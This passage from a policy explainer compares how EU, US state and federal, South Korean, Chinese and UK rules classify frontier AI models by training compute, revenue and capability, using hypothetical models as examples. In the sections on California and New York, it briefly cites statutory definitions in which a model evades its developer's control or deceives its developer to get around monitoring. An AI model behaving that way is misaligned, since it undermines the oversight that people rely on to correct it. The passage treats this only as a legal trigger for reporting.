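Model 2 is below the threshold, but the compute used to generate synthetic training data could take it there. Suppose that a model with 1 trillion parameters generated some of Model 2's training data, which nobody outside the company can access. Each generated token takes about 2 × 10^12 FLOP, or two operations per parameter, so generating about 1.85 trillion tokens would use the 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP that separate Model 2 from the threshold. If the developer kept only a tenth of those tokens, the kept tokens would make up 1.2 per cent of Model 2's training data, but generating the full set would still have taken the model to the threshold.

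The Commission might also designate Model 2 because of its reach, for example if 10,000 European businesses had registered to use it. Article 51 allows designation based on equivalent "impact" as well as equivalent capabilities. The provider could reply that Article 3(65) limits systemic risk to risks specific to high-impact capabilities, and that a popular model of middling ability poses no such risks. The Court of Justice would have to settle the point. The Commission's case would be much stronger if it could also show that the model was unusually capable in some area.

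The law presumes that Model 3 has systemic risk, but its developer might successfully rebut this. Model 3 has about the same size and training data as Llama 3.1 405B, which was close to the best models available when Meta released it in July 2024. A developer that trained such a model with similar methods in late 2026 could probably show that it was far behind the leading models. The Commission would weigh this against the model's training compute, which is nearly four times the threshold. Better training methods could also make Model 3 much more capable than Llama 3.1 405B, so the outcome would probably depend on its benchmark results.

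Model 4's training compute is twelve times the threshold, and its developer should notify the Commission roughly eleven months before the 347-day run ends. To rebut the presumption, the developer would need strong evidence, such as poor benchmark results after a failed training run.

The hardest case is a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP that matches the best models. Its developer might have trained it to imitate a much larger model, whose training compute doesn't count toward that figure. Legally, the model belongs in the category because it has high-impact capabilities, and its provider must comply with Article 55 from the moment the model has them.

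But the provider may not have to notify the European Commission. The Commission considers that, until it adopts a delegated act with other thresholds or benchmarks, a provider has to notify it only if the model exceeds the compute threshold or results from a large enough modification of a model already in the category. Article 52 is worded more broadly and requires notification whenever a model has high-impact capabilities, so a cautious provider would notify anyway. If the provider didn't, the Commission would have to discover the model itself, perhaps through published test results or an alert from the scientific panel, and then designate it, by which time the model might have been on the market for months.

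### Enforcement since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to investigate providers, order corrective measures and impose fines, as Soares explains in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026). The percentage gives the higher figure when turnover exceeds €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

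On 20 July 2026, the European Commission adopted detailed procedural rules covering its evaluations of models, including how it obtains access to them (Sorainen, *European Legal Update*, 2026). The Commission still prefers to begin with technical compliance dialogues, in which the AI Office and a provider discuss the provider's safety practices, and says it may use its formal powers if these dialogues aren't enough.

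It made its first formal requests for information within weeks. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives 24 August. Mätzler's date is probably right, because his firm represents providers in the EU and dealt with the AI Office directly.

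Sources also disagree about who received which questions. Mondaq describes two sets of requests, one to developers about safety, security, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published detailed summaries of their training data or taken part in the informal dialogues. Arab48 instead links the figure of more than 30 to safety and security measures, and says Chinese companies were among the recipients. Mondaq's more detailed account suggests that most of the requests were about copyright and training data. cash.ch names OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients of requests about attacks by their models.

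A request for information doesn't establish that a company has broken the law. The Commission must set a deadline in the request and warn the provider that it can be fined for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission can evaluate the model itself. It was still reviewing replies in October 2026, and no fine against a model provider appears to have followed by early December.

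The Commission's public statements have been firmer. On 11 September a spokesman said that AI companies needed to "get their house in order" and that the Commission could even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). Staffing may limit how far the Commission can follow through. A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

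Providers that placed a model on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The European Commission applies this deadline to the model's entire lifecycle, including later training by the same provider. On this reading, a company could keep improving a model released in early 2025 and still have until August 2027 to comply, while a competitor that started a new pre-training run would have to comply immediately. This gives companies a small incentive to keep building on old models rather than train new ones.

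## Frontier models and large frontier developers in US law

Congress has passed no equivalent of the EU's AI Act, so the binding US rules on the most powerful models come from the states. California, New York and Illinois have each written a law on "frontier models", which take more than 10^26 operations to train, ten times the EU's threshold for presuming systemic risk.

### Where the 10^26 figure came from

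The threshold of 10^26 operations entered US policy through President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order directed the Commerce Department to require reports from companies training models with more computation than this, including safety test results and the measures protecting the parameters from theft. The threshold was 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

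By then California's legislature had borrowed the figure for SB 1047, a bill that would have covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked for an approach based on evidence about how AI capabilities were developing. He then set up a working group, which emphasised whistleblower protection and alignment with leading safety practices, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer by the Future of Privacy Forum, a US think tank. On 29 September 2025 he signed a narrower successor, SB 53, which keeps the 10^26 figure but replaces the cost test with a revenue test.

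New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, with amendments that brought it close to SB 53. Illinois legislators passed SB 315 in 2026. A Utah bill, HB 286, also used thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue. It cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable", as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports.

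### The definitions in SB 53

SB 53 sets three conditions for a foundation model: its training data must be broad, its developer must have designed it to produce general output, and it must be possible to adapt it to many different tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". Including integer operations matters because some chips can do part of the work in whole numbers, which a count of floating-point operations alone would miss.

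The second condition depends on how the developer designed the model, whereas the EU definition depends on what the model can competently do. Suppose a company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model designed only to write software, and the model turns out to be good at chemistry and law as well. It would clearly be a general-purpose model in the EU. In California, the company could at least argue that it had not designed the model for generality.

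A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained or started training a frontier model, and has used or intends to use enough computing power to pass the threshold. A developer gains this status when training starts, before the model is released.

A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer, that it controls, or that have the same owner. A laboratory with no sales of its own therefore counts as large if a big technology company controls it, while an independent laboratory with $200 million in revenue does not, even if investors have given it billions of dollars.

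Most of the duties concern catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work with a frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
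- acts without meaningful human oversight in a way that amounts to a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Under the statute, the conduct and the harm must occur together, so the prospect of a model escaping its developer's control and doing little damage is not a catastrophic risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists the three kinds of conduct alongside the death toll and the damage, which suggests that any one of them is enough. The definition also excludes information that is publicly available in a similar form, lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute. It has no equivalent of the harms to fundamental rights or to society as a whole that count towards systemic risk in the EU.

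All frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they deploy a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers must also write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework", which explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including those from internal use of their models.

### What counts towards 10^26

The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that the developer applies to a preceding foundation model. A developer can't stay below the threshold by stopping pre-training at 9 × 10^25 operations and doing the rest of the training as reinforcement learning.

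The statute does not specify which computing counts in reinforcement learning, where the model generates answers and the developer then trains it on them. Only the training step changes the parameters. But the statute refers to computing "for" reinforcement learning, which requires generating the answers, so the better reading probably includes both steps.

After its original training run, Model 3 is 6.2 × 10^25 FLOP short of the threshold. Reinforcement learning on about 19 trillion tokens would close that gap if the compute used to generate the tokens counts towards the total, since each token then takes 8 operations per parameter. If only the training compute counts, each token takes 6 operations per parameter and it would take about 26 trillion tokens.

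Synthetic data raises a similar problem, because California's definition doesn't mention the computation used to generate it, while the European Commission's guidelines do. A developer could argue that generating training data with a separate model is neither part of the training run nor a modification. The definition also gives no method for estimating computation and no margin of error.

### Model 3, Model 4 and a small firm

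As first trained, Model 3 is a foundation model but not a frontier model, because its total training compute is 38 per cent of the threshold. The EU presumes that it poses systemic risk, but California imposes none of the duties described above on its developer for this model, however rich the developer is.

Model 4 is a frontier model. On the cluster of 10,000 chips, its training run takes 347 days and passes the threshold of 10^26 operations around day 290. Its developer is a frontier developer from the first day because it intended to pass that threshold. California doesn't require the developer to announce that training has begun. Whether the developer must publish a framework depends on its revenue.

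If a small firm obtains Model 4's parameters and fine-tunes them on a billion tokens of medical text, it uses about 6 × 10^21 operations, or 0.006 per cent of the threshold. The fine-tuned model is still a frontier model, since its total includes the original training run. But the firm is probably not a frontier developer, because that definition depends on the computing power "the person has used, or intends to use". To reach the threshold itself, the firm would have to train Model 4 on nearly 17 trillion tokens.

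A weaker argument for the opposite conclusion is that the definition of a frontier developer refers back to the technical specification of a frontier model, which counts compute from the original training run. If a court accepted this, the small firm would have to produce a transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework, because its revenue is low. SB 1047 would have avoided the doubt by covering anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

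The more natural reading could leave a frontier model without a frontier developer, so nobody would have to report on it. Suppose one company publishes Model 3 and another adds 6.3 × 10^25 operations of further training. The total is just over 10^26, so the new model is a frontier model, but neither company has used that much computing power itself. A judge might well avoid this outcome by counting the original training run towards the second company's total.

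### California, New York and Illinois compared

Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* finds that the two statutes regulate almost the same models and companies. The table also includes Illinois's SB 315 as legislators passed it, using the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* as the source for that bill.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315, as passed |
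|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | The same, but only for models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in New York; exempts universities' academic research | Models above 10^26 operations; more duties for developers that pass a revenue test |
| Published framework | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers | Yes, for large developers |
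| Incident deadline | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours |
| Audit | None | None | Independent third-party audits of large developers |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | $3 million for repeat violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Awaiting the governor's signature in June 2026 |

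SB 315 appears to have become law over the summer, since federal legislators began to list it among the state statutes on frontier safety.

New York's reporting deadline is stricter than the table suggests, because it runs from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or, if earlier, from when it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has. A developer that forms such a belief on 1 March must report to New York's Department of Financial Services by 4 March. In California, a developer has 15 days after discovering the incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services, so companies that operate in both states will in practice face New York's deadline first.

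California and New York use the same narrow definition of a critical safety incident. Theft of Model 4's parameters or loss of control over the model counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. However, if a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, the incident is reportable without any injury, provided the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

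The states differ on whistleblower protection and registration. California protects employees who work on these risks when they report dangers or violations, and it requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel. Illinois has similar protections, but New York has none. In New York, a large frontier developer can't develop, deploy or operate a frontier model unless it has registered with the state by filing a statement of its ownership and contacts. The state doesn't assess the model before accepting the filing. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. Illinois has a similar disclosure programme.

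The states also differ in how they can revise their rules. New York's financial regulator can make detailed rules, while California's Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the definitions. The 10^26 figure in SB 53 therefore stays in place until the legislature changes it.

### What legislators removed along the way

SB 1047 would have required developers to have a safety protocol, cybersecurity protections and a way to fully shut down a model before they began training it. It would also have required annual independent audits and incident reports within 72 hours. SB 53 has none of these requirements and focuses on deployment, which makes it far less useful to anyone who wants to stop a training run.

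SB 53 also has lower maximum penalties than SB 1047. Under SB 1047, the penalty could have been up to 10 per cent of the model's compute cost for a first violation and up to 30 per cent for later ones. Renting the chips for Model 4 at an assumed $2 an hour would cost about $167 million, so the maximum penalties would have been about $17 million and $50 million. The maximum under SB 53 is $1 million. An earlier draft of SB 53 would have let the attorney general update the definitions directly.

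The RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed was much tougher than the version Hochul signed. The legislature's version prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", with penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. A test of unreasonable risk is closer to ordinary negligence than to strict liability, which is how the Future of Privacy Forum describes the prohibition. The legislature's version was more lenient in one respect, because the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did.

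The original RAISE Act also measured a developer's size by its spending, and applied to developers that had spent more than $100 million on compute. A start-up that had trained Model 4 and earned almost nothing would have been a large developer under that test, but it doesn't need to publish a framework under the revenue test that replaced it.

### The tiers of the FRONTIER Act

The main federal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), combines both tests. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. In June they had released a 269-page discussion draft of a wider "Great American AI Act", which they then split into 11 bills (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

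The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a foundation model as SB 53 does, but adds that someone must make the model available or use it in interstate or foreign commerce. The threshold for a frontier model is also 10^26 operations, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The bill sorts developers into three tiers. The dollar figures for these tiers cover the previous 36 months, include affiliates, and are recalculated on the first day of each month.

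| Tier | Gross revenue over 36 months | AI development spending over 36 months | Main duties added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No test | No test | Transparency reports; incident reports within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Published framework; annual compliance audit; registration |
| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Continuing assessment by a licensed verification organisation |

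Spending includes anything a company pays for developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating AI, however it accounts for the cost. A company must pass both tests to enter a tier, and the duties of the tiers below also apply to it.

The federal and Californian tests can put the same company in different classes. A start-up that earns $30 million a year and has spent $2 billion on AI over three years is large under the federal bill but not in California. A software company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $400 million on AI, including training Model 4, is large in California but only a frontier developer under the federal bill. A laboratory that has spent $5 billion of its investors' money and sold nothing is large under neither. Spending is arguably a better guide than revenue to who can train a dangerous model, so the federal test is weakened by its revenue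 requirement, which excludes heavy spenders with no sales.

The June draft applied the $50 million revenue test to every frontier developer. The July bill applies it only to the second tier, so a company with no revenue must still publish transparency reports and report incidents if it trains a model above the threshold.

A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would review the thresholds at least every two years and could raise those for compute, revenue and spending, but not lower them. The bill would require the official to consider improvements in the efficiency of algorithms and hardware, even though such improvements are a reason to lower the compute threshold. The European Commission can raise or lower its own threshold.

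The bill still needs minor corrections. For example, its definition of a frontier developer refers to "subsection (l)", but the definitions are numbered rather than lettered. The reference is evidently to the twelfth definition, "frontier model", since l is the twelfth letter of the alphabet.

The federal definition of a critical safety incident is much wider than California's in one respect. It makes theft of a frontier model's parameters, or loss of control of the model, reportable even if no one is hurt.

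### Two kinds of outside check

Large frontier developers would have to hire an outside auditor every year to check whether they had followed their own framework. Neither the developer nor the auditor would be allowed a financial interest in the other, and payment couldn't depend on the result. The states leave the content of a framework mostly to the developer, but the Under Secretary would have to set minimum requirements for it within 180 days of the bill becoming law.

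For very large developers, a licensed independent verification organisation would also examine whether the framework and the safeguards were good enough. The procedure has fixed deadlines:

1. The organisation sends its report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months, with any corrective action it recommends.
2. Within 14 days, the developer describes what it has done or will do in response.
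3. Within another 7 days, the organisation gives a signed opinion on whether that response is adequate.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the findings and the opinion to the Under Secretary, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If new information overturns an earlier favourable finding, the organisation has seven days to issue a supplemental report. If it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Commerce Secretary, who could then issue an emergency order.

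Assessors would apply a standard called "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which a developer meets if a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The standard sets no upper limit on risk, so a model with enormous anticipated benefits could pass even if it carried a higher risk of mass casualties than a less useful one. The bill doesn't specify how to weigh economic gains for some people against deaths among others, so the verification organisations would have to propose methods when they applied for licences.

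The assessors' independence is also questionable, because each developer chooses and hires its own. The bill tries to address this by requiring assessors to prove they are independent of the AI industry. An assessor can lose its licence if a model it verified falls short, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy, which gives it a reason to report problems. But assessors would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, with an exception for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury. The bill itself doesn't oblige developers to adopt the assessors' recommendations, though the Under Secretary's rules could make some corrective action mandatory.

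Most breaches would carry a penalty of up to $1 million, and each day of a continuing breach would count as a separate violation. In practice these penalties look heavier than the state ones, since a 30-day breach could cost up to $30 million, while in California it might count as a single violation with a maximum of $1 million. The Future of Privacy Forum, however, suggested that the same structure in the June draft might be less stringent than the state laws, which don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day. State attorneys general who opted in could also bring cases.

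### Which state laws would survive

Section 9(b) of the bill would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, RAISE and SB 315 as the targets. States could still regulate how people use AI systems, protect children, set rules for their own purchases, and enforce laws that don't single out AI developers. California's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the clause concerns what developers disclose, not what their employees do.

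California might argue in court that its obligations aren't "new" because they date from 2025. The sponsors clearly meant to displace those obligations, and if "new" excluded them, the ban on enforcing such laws would have little effect on existing statutes. But judges would have to start from the wording.

The timing is a more practical problem. Section 9 would take effect when the bill became law, but large developers wouldn't have to publish a federal framework until at least a year later. Until then, nobody could enforce any rule requiring one. Some developers, such as the software company in the earlier example, would permanently lose their Californian duty to publish a framework and have no federal duty in its place.

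The clause on incident reporting covers any AI model. For example, a state couldn't require reports of safety incidents involving Model 3, even though the federal bill doesn't require them.

H.R. 9925 would pre-empt certain state laws indefinitely. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports that at a debate on 1 December, Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator behind HB 286, criticised a three-year provision in the bill. That time limit was in the June draft, which would have barred state laws specifically regulating the development of AI models. H.R. 9925 covers fewer kinds of law.

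Trahan has since changed her position. On 19 November she released an outline of a rewrite with "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She hasn't released the full text. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build their successors. Obernolte hadn't agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

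With a federal floor, the bill would lose most of its appeal to the technology industry, which wants one set of rules for the whole country. A floor would also create a new kind of dispute over whether to compare a state law with the federal one as a whole or provision by provision. New York's law, for example, has a shorter deadline than California's but no whistleblower protections.

### The end of this Congress

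The House sent H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce Committee, and in part to its science committee, the day it was introduced. *US HB9925* (2026), the bill's record on the legislative tracker LegiScan, showed no further action by early September. That month Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November and a possible floor vote in December.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill that hasn't become law by then lapses. Sponsors would have to reintroduce the FRONTIER Act under a new number and restart the committee process. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate in November. Trahan will be in the majority and Obernolte in the minority, so her rewrite is the more likely starting point.

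A federal law that left stricter state rules in place still wouldn't pass easily. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to support it. President Trump could veto it, and Democrats alone don't have the two-thirds majorities in both chambers needed to override him. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and this law would hardly fit that description.

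The administration has also tried to weaken state AI laws without Congress. In December 2025 Trump ordered the attorney general to form a task force to challenge those laws in court. None of these efforts has produced a federal statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out. California's law therefore remains in force, and New York's is still due to take effect.

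### Executive Order 14409

Trump's Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns "covered frontier models". Officials identify these by their ability to carry out advanced cyber operations, not by a compute threshold. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to develop a classified set of benchmarks and decide how capable a model must be to qualify. The director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model qualifies, after consulting other officials.

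Under this test, Model 4 might not qualify if it was poor at finding and exploiting software flaws. Model 2, with about a nineteenth of Model 4's compute, could qualify if its developer had trained it intensively for that work. The threshold is secret, so outsiders can't check which models exceed it or whether officials apply it consistently. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but had no special hacking ability would not qualify.

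Developers can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. If it does, they can give the government access for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using its provisions to create a mandatory licence or approval for new models. The Congressional Research Service warns that the scheme will have gaps if major developers decline to take part, if officials define the category narrowly, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks.

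## Categories in South Korea, China and the United Kingdom

South Korea uses the same compute threshold as the US state laws, 10^26 FLOP, but adds two conditions. China's binding rules apply to services offered to the public, whatever the model's size. The United Kingdom has no statute on frontier models and relies on developers to cooperate with a government testing institute.

### South Korea's three conditions

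South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024. The Act and its enforcement decree took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The Act's safety duties for the most powerful systems came after the EU's duties for models with systemic risk, which had applied since August 2025. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reports that officials called the South Korean duties a world first, which is true only if the EU is excluded.

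Article 32 of the Act applies to AI systems whose cumulative training compute reaches a level set by presidential decree. Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, sets out the decree's three conditions:

- the system's training compute is at least 10^26 FLOP;
- the system uses state-of-the-art AI technology;
- its level of risk could have a broad and significant impact on human life, physical safety or fundamental rights.

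A system must meet all three conditions, Digital Today reports. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*, which summarises the September 2025 drafts, treats high risk as an alternative to the compute threshold, but the final decree makes it an additional condition. Systems in this category are usually called "high-performance AI".

The Korean category is narrower than the American one because of its two extra conditions, but wider in that Article 32 covers AI systems of any kind, while the US laws cover only foundation models. A system trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP solely to predict the weather would not be a frontier model in California, but it could qualify in South Korea if it was advanced and risky enough.

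It is also unclear how to count the computation of a system that contains several models. Suppose a product combines two models, each trained with 6 × 10^25 FLOP. Neither is a frontier model in the United States. But Article 32 refers to the cumulative computation of the system, so the Korean ministry could arguably add the two figures and reach 1.2 × 10^26.

The threshold will probably affect few systems at first. Park found that no Korean model had reached it by early 2026, and that only a few American ones probably had. He cites Epoch AI's estimates of 5 × 10^26 FLOP for Grok 4 and 3.8 × 10^26 for GPT-4.5, but calls such figures speculative. IAPP's *South Korea's AI act designed to be all roar, no bite*, an opinion piece on the draft decree, interprets the high threshold as a sign that the government doesn't want to regulate much.

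### Model 4 in South Korea

With an estimated 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, Model 4 probably meets the first condition. Whether it meets the second is debatable, because it is an ordinary dense language model and its developer could argue that the technology is no longer state of the art. The third condition depends on what the model can do and who can use it. In California, the developer could not make arguments based on the second or third condition.

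Under the second condition, an old system can also drop out of the category, which can't happen under the US laws. Model 4 could stop qualifying in South Korea once newer technology has surpassed it.

The Korean safety duties do not depend on company size. If a small firm fine-tunes Model 4 on medical text and sells the result in South Korea, the system's cumulative training compute still includes the compute used to train Model 4. The firm would probably count as a developer, since the Act defines one as a person or company that "develops and provides" AI. It could then have the full safety duties, whereas in California it would probably have none.

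The law covers foreign companies if their systems may affect users in South Korea, according to Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*. A company with no address there must appoint a local representative if it meets any of several criteria, such as total annual revenue above 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million) or an average of a million daily users in the country.

A developer that uses Model 4 only internally probably has no safety duties, because it doesn't provide the model to anyone. The ministry's guidelines similarly exclude companies that use other developers' AI internally to develop their own products.

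### Duties and penalties

The operator of a high-performance system must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle. It must also set up a risk management system that monitors and responds to safety incidents. It must submit the results of both to the Minister of Science and ICT.

The ministry's September 2025 draft set deadlines for these submissions. An operator would report within three months of confirmation that its system was in the category, within one month of a major change or new risk, within seven days of a serious incident, and otherwise once a year. Model 4 passes 10^26 FLOP around day 290 of its 347-day training run. Even if confirmation came that day, the first report would be due about a month after training ended.

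The draft guidelines also offered three ways to measure cumulative compute: a theoretical estimate, a statistical one, and logs from the hardware.

The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000. Renting the chips to train Model 4 would cost about 8,000 times as much. According to IAPP's *Analyzing South Korea's Framework Act on the Development of AI*, a company can be fined for failing to tell users about AI, failing to appoint a local representative, or disobeying an order from the minister. A company that neglects its safety duties therefore risks a fine only if it also ignores an order to correct the problem.

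The orders themselves could matter more. The minister can inspect companies and issue suspension or corrective orders, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*. The ministry has announced a one-year grace period, until January 2027, when it will not impose fines and will investigate only serious cases, such as deaths or human rights abuses. One legislator had proposed delaying enforcement for three years, but her bill did not win support in committee.

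### A second category, based on use

South Korea also has a category of "high-impact AI", which depends on what a system is used for. It covers systems that could significantly affect people's lives, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as energy, medical devices, hiring and lending. Operators must manage risks, explain the system's results, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records. A system can be in both categories and have both sets of duties, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out.

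The ministry interprets this second category narrowly and says that few systems other than highly automated cars currently qualify. Its interpretation of "users" also produces odd results. If a company buys software to screen job applicants, the ministry treats the company as the user whom the developer must protect. Under the EU's rules, the company would have duties towards the applicants.

The guidelines don't settle whether the developer of a general-purpose model has high-impact duties for uses it can't control, such as a Korean bank using Model 4 to assess loans. The presidential council on AI strategy, of which Park is a member, has asked the ministry to exclude general-purpose models from the high-impact category. The uncertainty remained in November, when a lawyer at a Seoul conference criticised the Act for leaving it unclear who has which duties, according to 김 (2026), in *어디까지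 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*.

### Proposals to change the Korean law

*고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건* (안, 2026) reports that legislators introduced nine bills to amend the Act between 22 June and 3 August 2026. The most relevant bill would let the state designate and manage AI models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. This power would resemble the European Commission's power to designate models, and could cover a dangerous model trained with less than 10^26 FLOP. Another bill would require companies to define in advance what an AI agent may do.

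South Korea's AI strategy committee decided on 6 November to amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before creating new ones, according to 김 (2026) in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. It made an exception for defence and national security, which the Act doesn't cover and which will get separate legislation.

Park argues that the ministry should reconsider the compute threshold because computation during inference now contributes so much to what a system can do. ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025) calls such thresholds blunt and recommends judging systems by their performance.

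### China: rules for public services

Chinese regulators have written separate rules for particular applications of AI. Park lists four sets, which cover recommendation algorithms (in force since March 2022), realistic synthetic media (January 2023), generative AI services (August 2023) and the labelling of AI-generated content (September 2025). None has a compute threshold. A group of Chinese scholars drafted a general AI law in 2024, but Park thinks it is unlikely to be adopted.

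China's most important rules for large models are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services. Under Article 2, they apply to services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. If a service can influence public opinion or mobilise people, Article 17 also requires its provider to carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

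In practice the filing works much like a licence, since companies normally wait for clearance before they open a chatbot to the public. A national standard in force since November 2025, GB/T 45654, describes how to check training data and test a model's answers. The standard is only recommended, but a provider that ignores it will find it harder to complete the filing. Much of the testing concerns content, including political content that the authorities prohibit.

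Chinese official bodies discuss the dangers that frontier laws elsewhere address. In September 2025 a national standards committee, TC260, published version 2.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework. It warns that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and that humans could lose control of advanced systems. It suggests grading risks by a system's application, level of intelligence and scale of use, but gives no figure for training compute. The framework is non-binding guidance.

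China's amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since 1 January 2026, is binding, but its article on AI is very general. The article commits the state to supporting AI research and to strengthening risk monitoring, risk assessment and safety supervision. It doesn't require developers to test their models for dangerous capabilities or to report large training runs.

The Interim Measures expressly exclude organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. If a Chinese company trained Model 4 and only its own engineers used it, the company wouldn't have to file the model or assess its security under these rules. A start-up that offered Model 1 as a public chatbot would normally have to do both, even though Model 4 took about 6,700 times as much computation to train. Data protection and cybersecurity laws would still apply to both companies.

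The regulator can therefore delay a public launch, but these rules don't let it delay training or internal use. A company could train Model 4, use it for a year to write software or do research, and start the filing process only when it wanted to release a product.

### The United Kingdom: testing by agreement

The British government chose in 2023 to regulate AI through existing regulators, such as those for data protection, medicines and financial services. It wrote in that year's white paper that it would "not assign rules or risk levels to entire sectors or technologies". In July 2024 a new government announced that it would seek to legislate on the most powerful models. It still hasn't introduced such a bill, and its AI update of 7 September 2026 lists none.

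The UK's main public body concerned with these models is the AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. It was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the US think tank CSIS, cites the new name as one sign that governments have been talking less about safety.

The institute can test models that developers agree to share, including before release, and publish its findings. In 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. It also does its own research, shares testing software and advises ministers. But it has no legal power to demand access to a model, fine a developer, delay a release or stop a training run.

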